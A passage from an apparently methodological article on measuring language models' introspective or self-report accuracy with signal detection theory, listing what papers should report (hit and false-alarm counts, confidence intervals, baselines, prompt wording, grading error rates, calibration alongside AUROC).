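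The formula assumes that trials are independent. Three hundred copies of one prompt, run at temperature 0, count as one trial. Even the trial number in the prompt can matter, as it did for Gemma 3 27B. No-signal trials should therefore vary in the same ways as signal trials.

### What a paper should report

The minimum to report is four counts for each model and condition: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Readers can use them to calculate accuracy, F1, d', c, the base rate and the number of trials. For the ten models in the study by Bai and colleagues, this would be a table of 40 numbers for each text length.

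Some further details are necessary to interpret the counts:

1. The formula and sign convention for c, the correction for rates of 0 or 1, and a confidence interval for each measure. Lindsey's ten successes in 50 trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. If a rate is at its limit, the paper should give a bound and say that d' and c cannot be separated.
2. The scores of a model that always says yes and one that always says no, and the score of a predictor that sees only the input.
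3. AUROC whenever graded scores exist, together with c at the threshold the model actually uses. If thresholds differ widely between conditions, d_a should replace d'.
4. The exact question and the order of the answers, with separate results for each wording and order.
5. For any manipulation of the model or prompt, the results of each control question, including its score before the manipulation.
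6. How the researchers decided which answers were correct, and how often that method was wrong. In a manual check of 1,200 judgments, Cacioli found a missed-match rate of 30%, where the automatic marking had counted correct answers as wrong. Such errors turn hits into false alarms. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and says yes to 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its d' is 1.9. Marking 70 of the right answers as wrong, whatever the model said about them, lowers it to 1.6.
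7. For confidence ratings, a calibration score and AUROC side by side. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to include a calibration score and consider AUROC less useful in practice, but calibration alone would not show whether the ratings help anyone find the errors.
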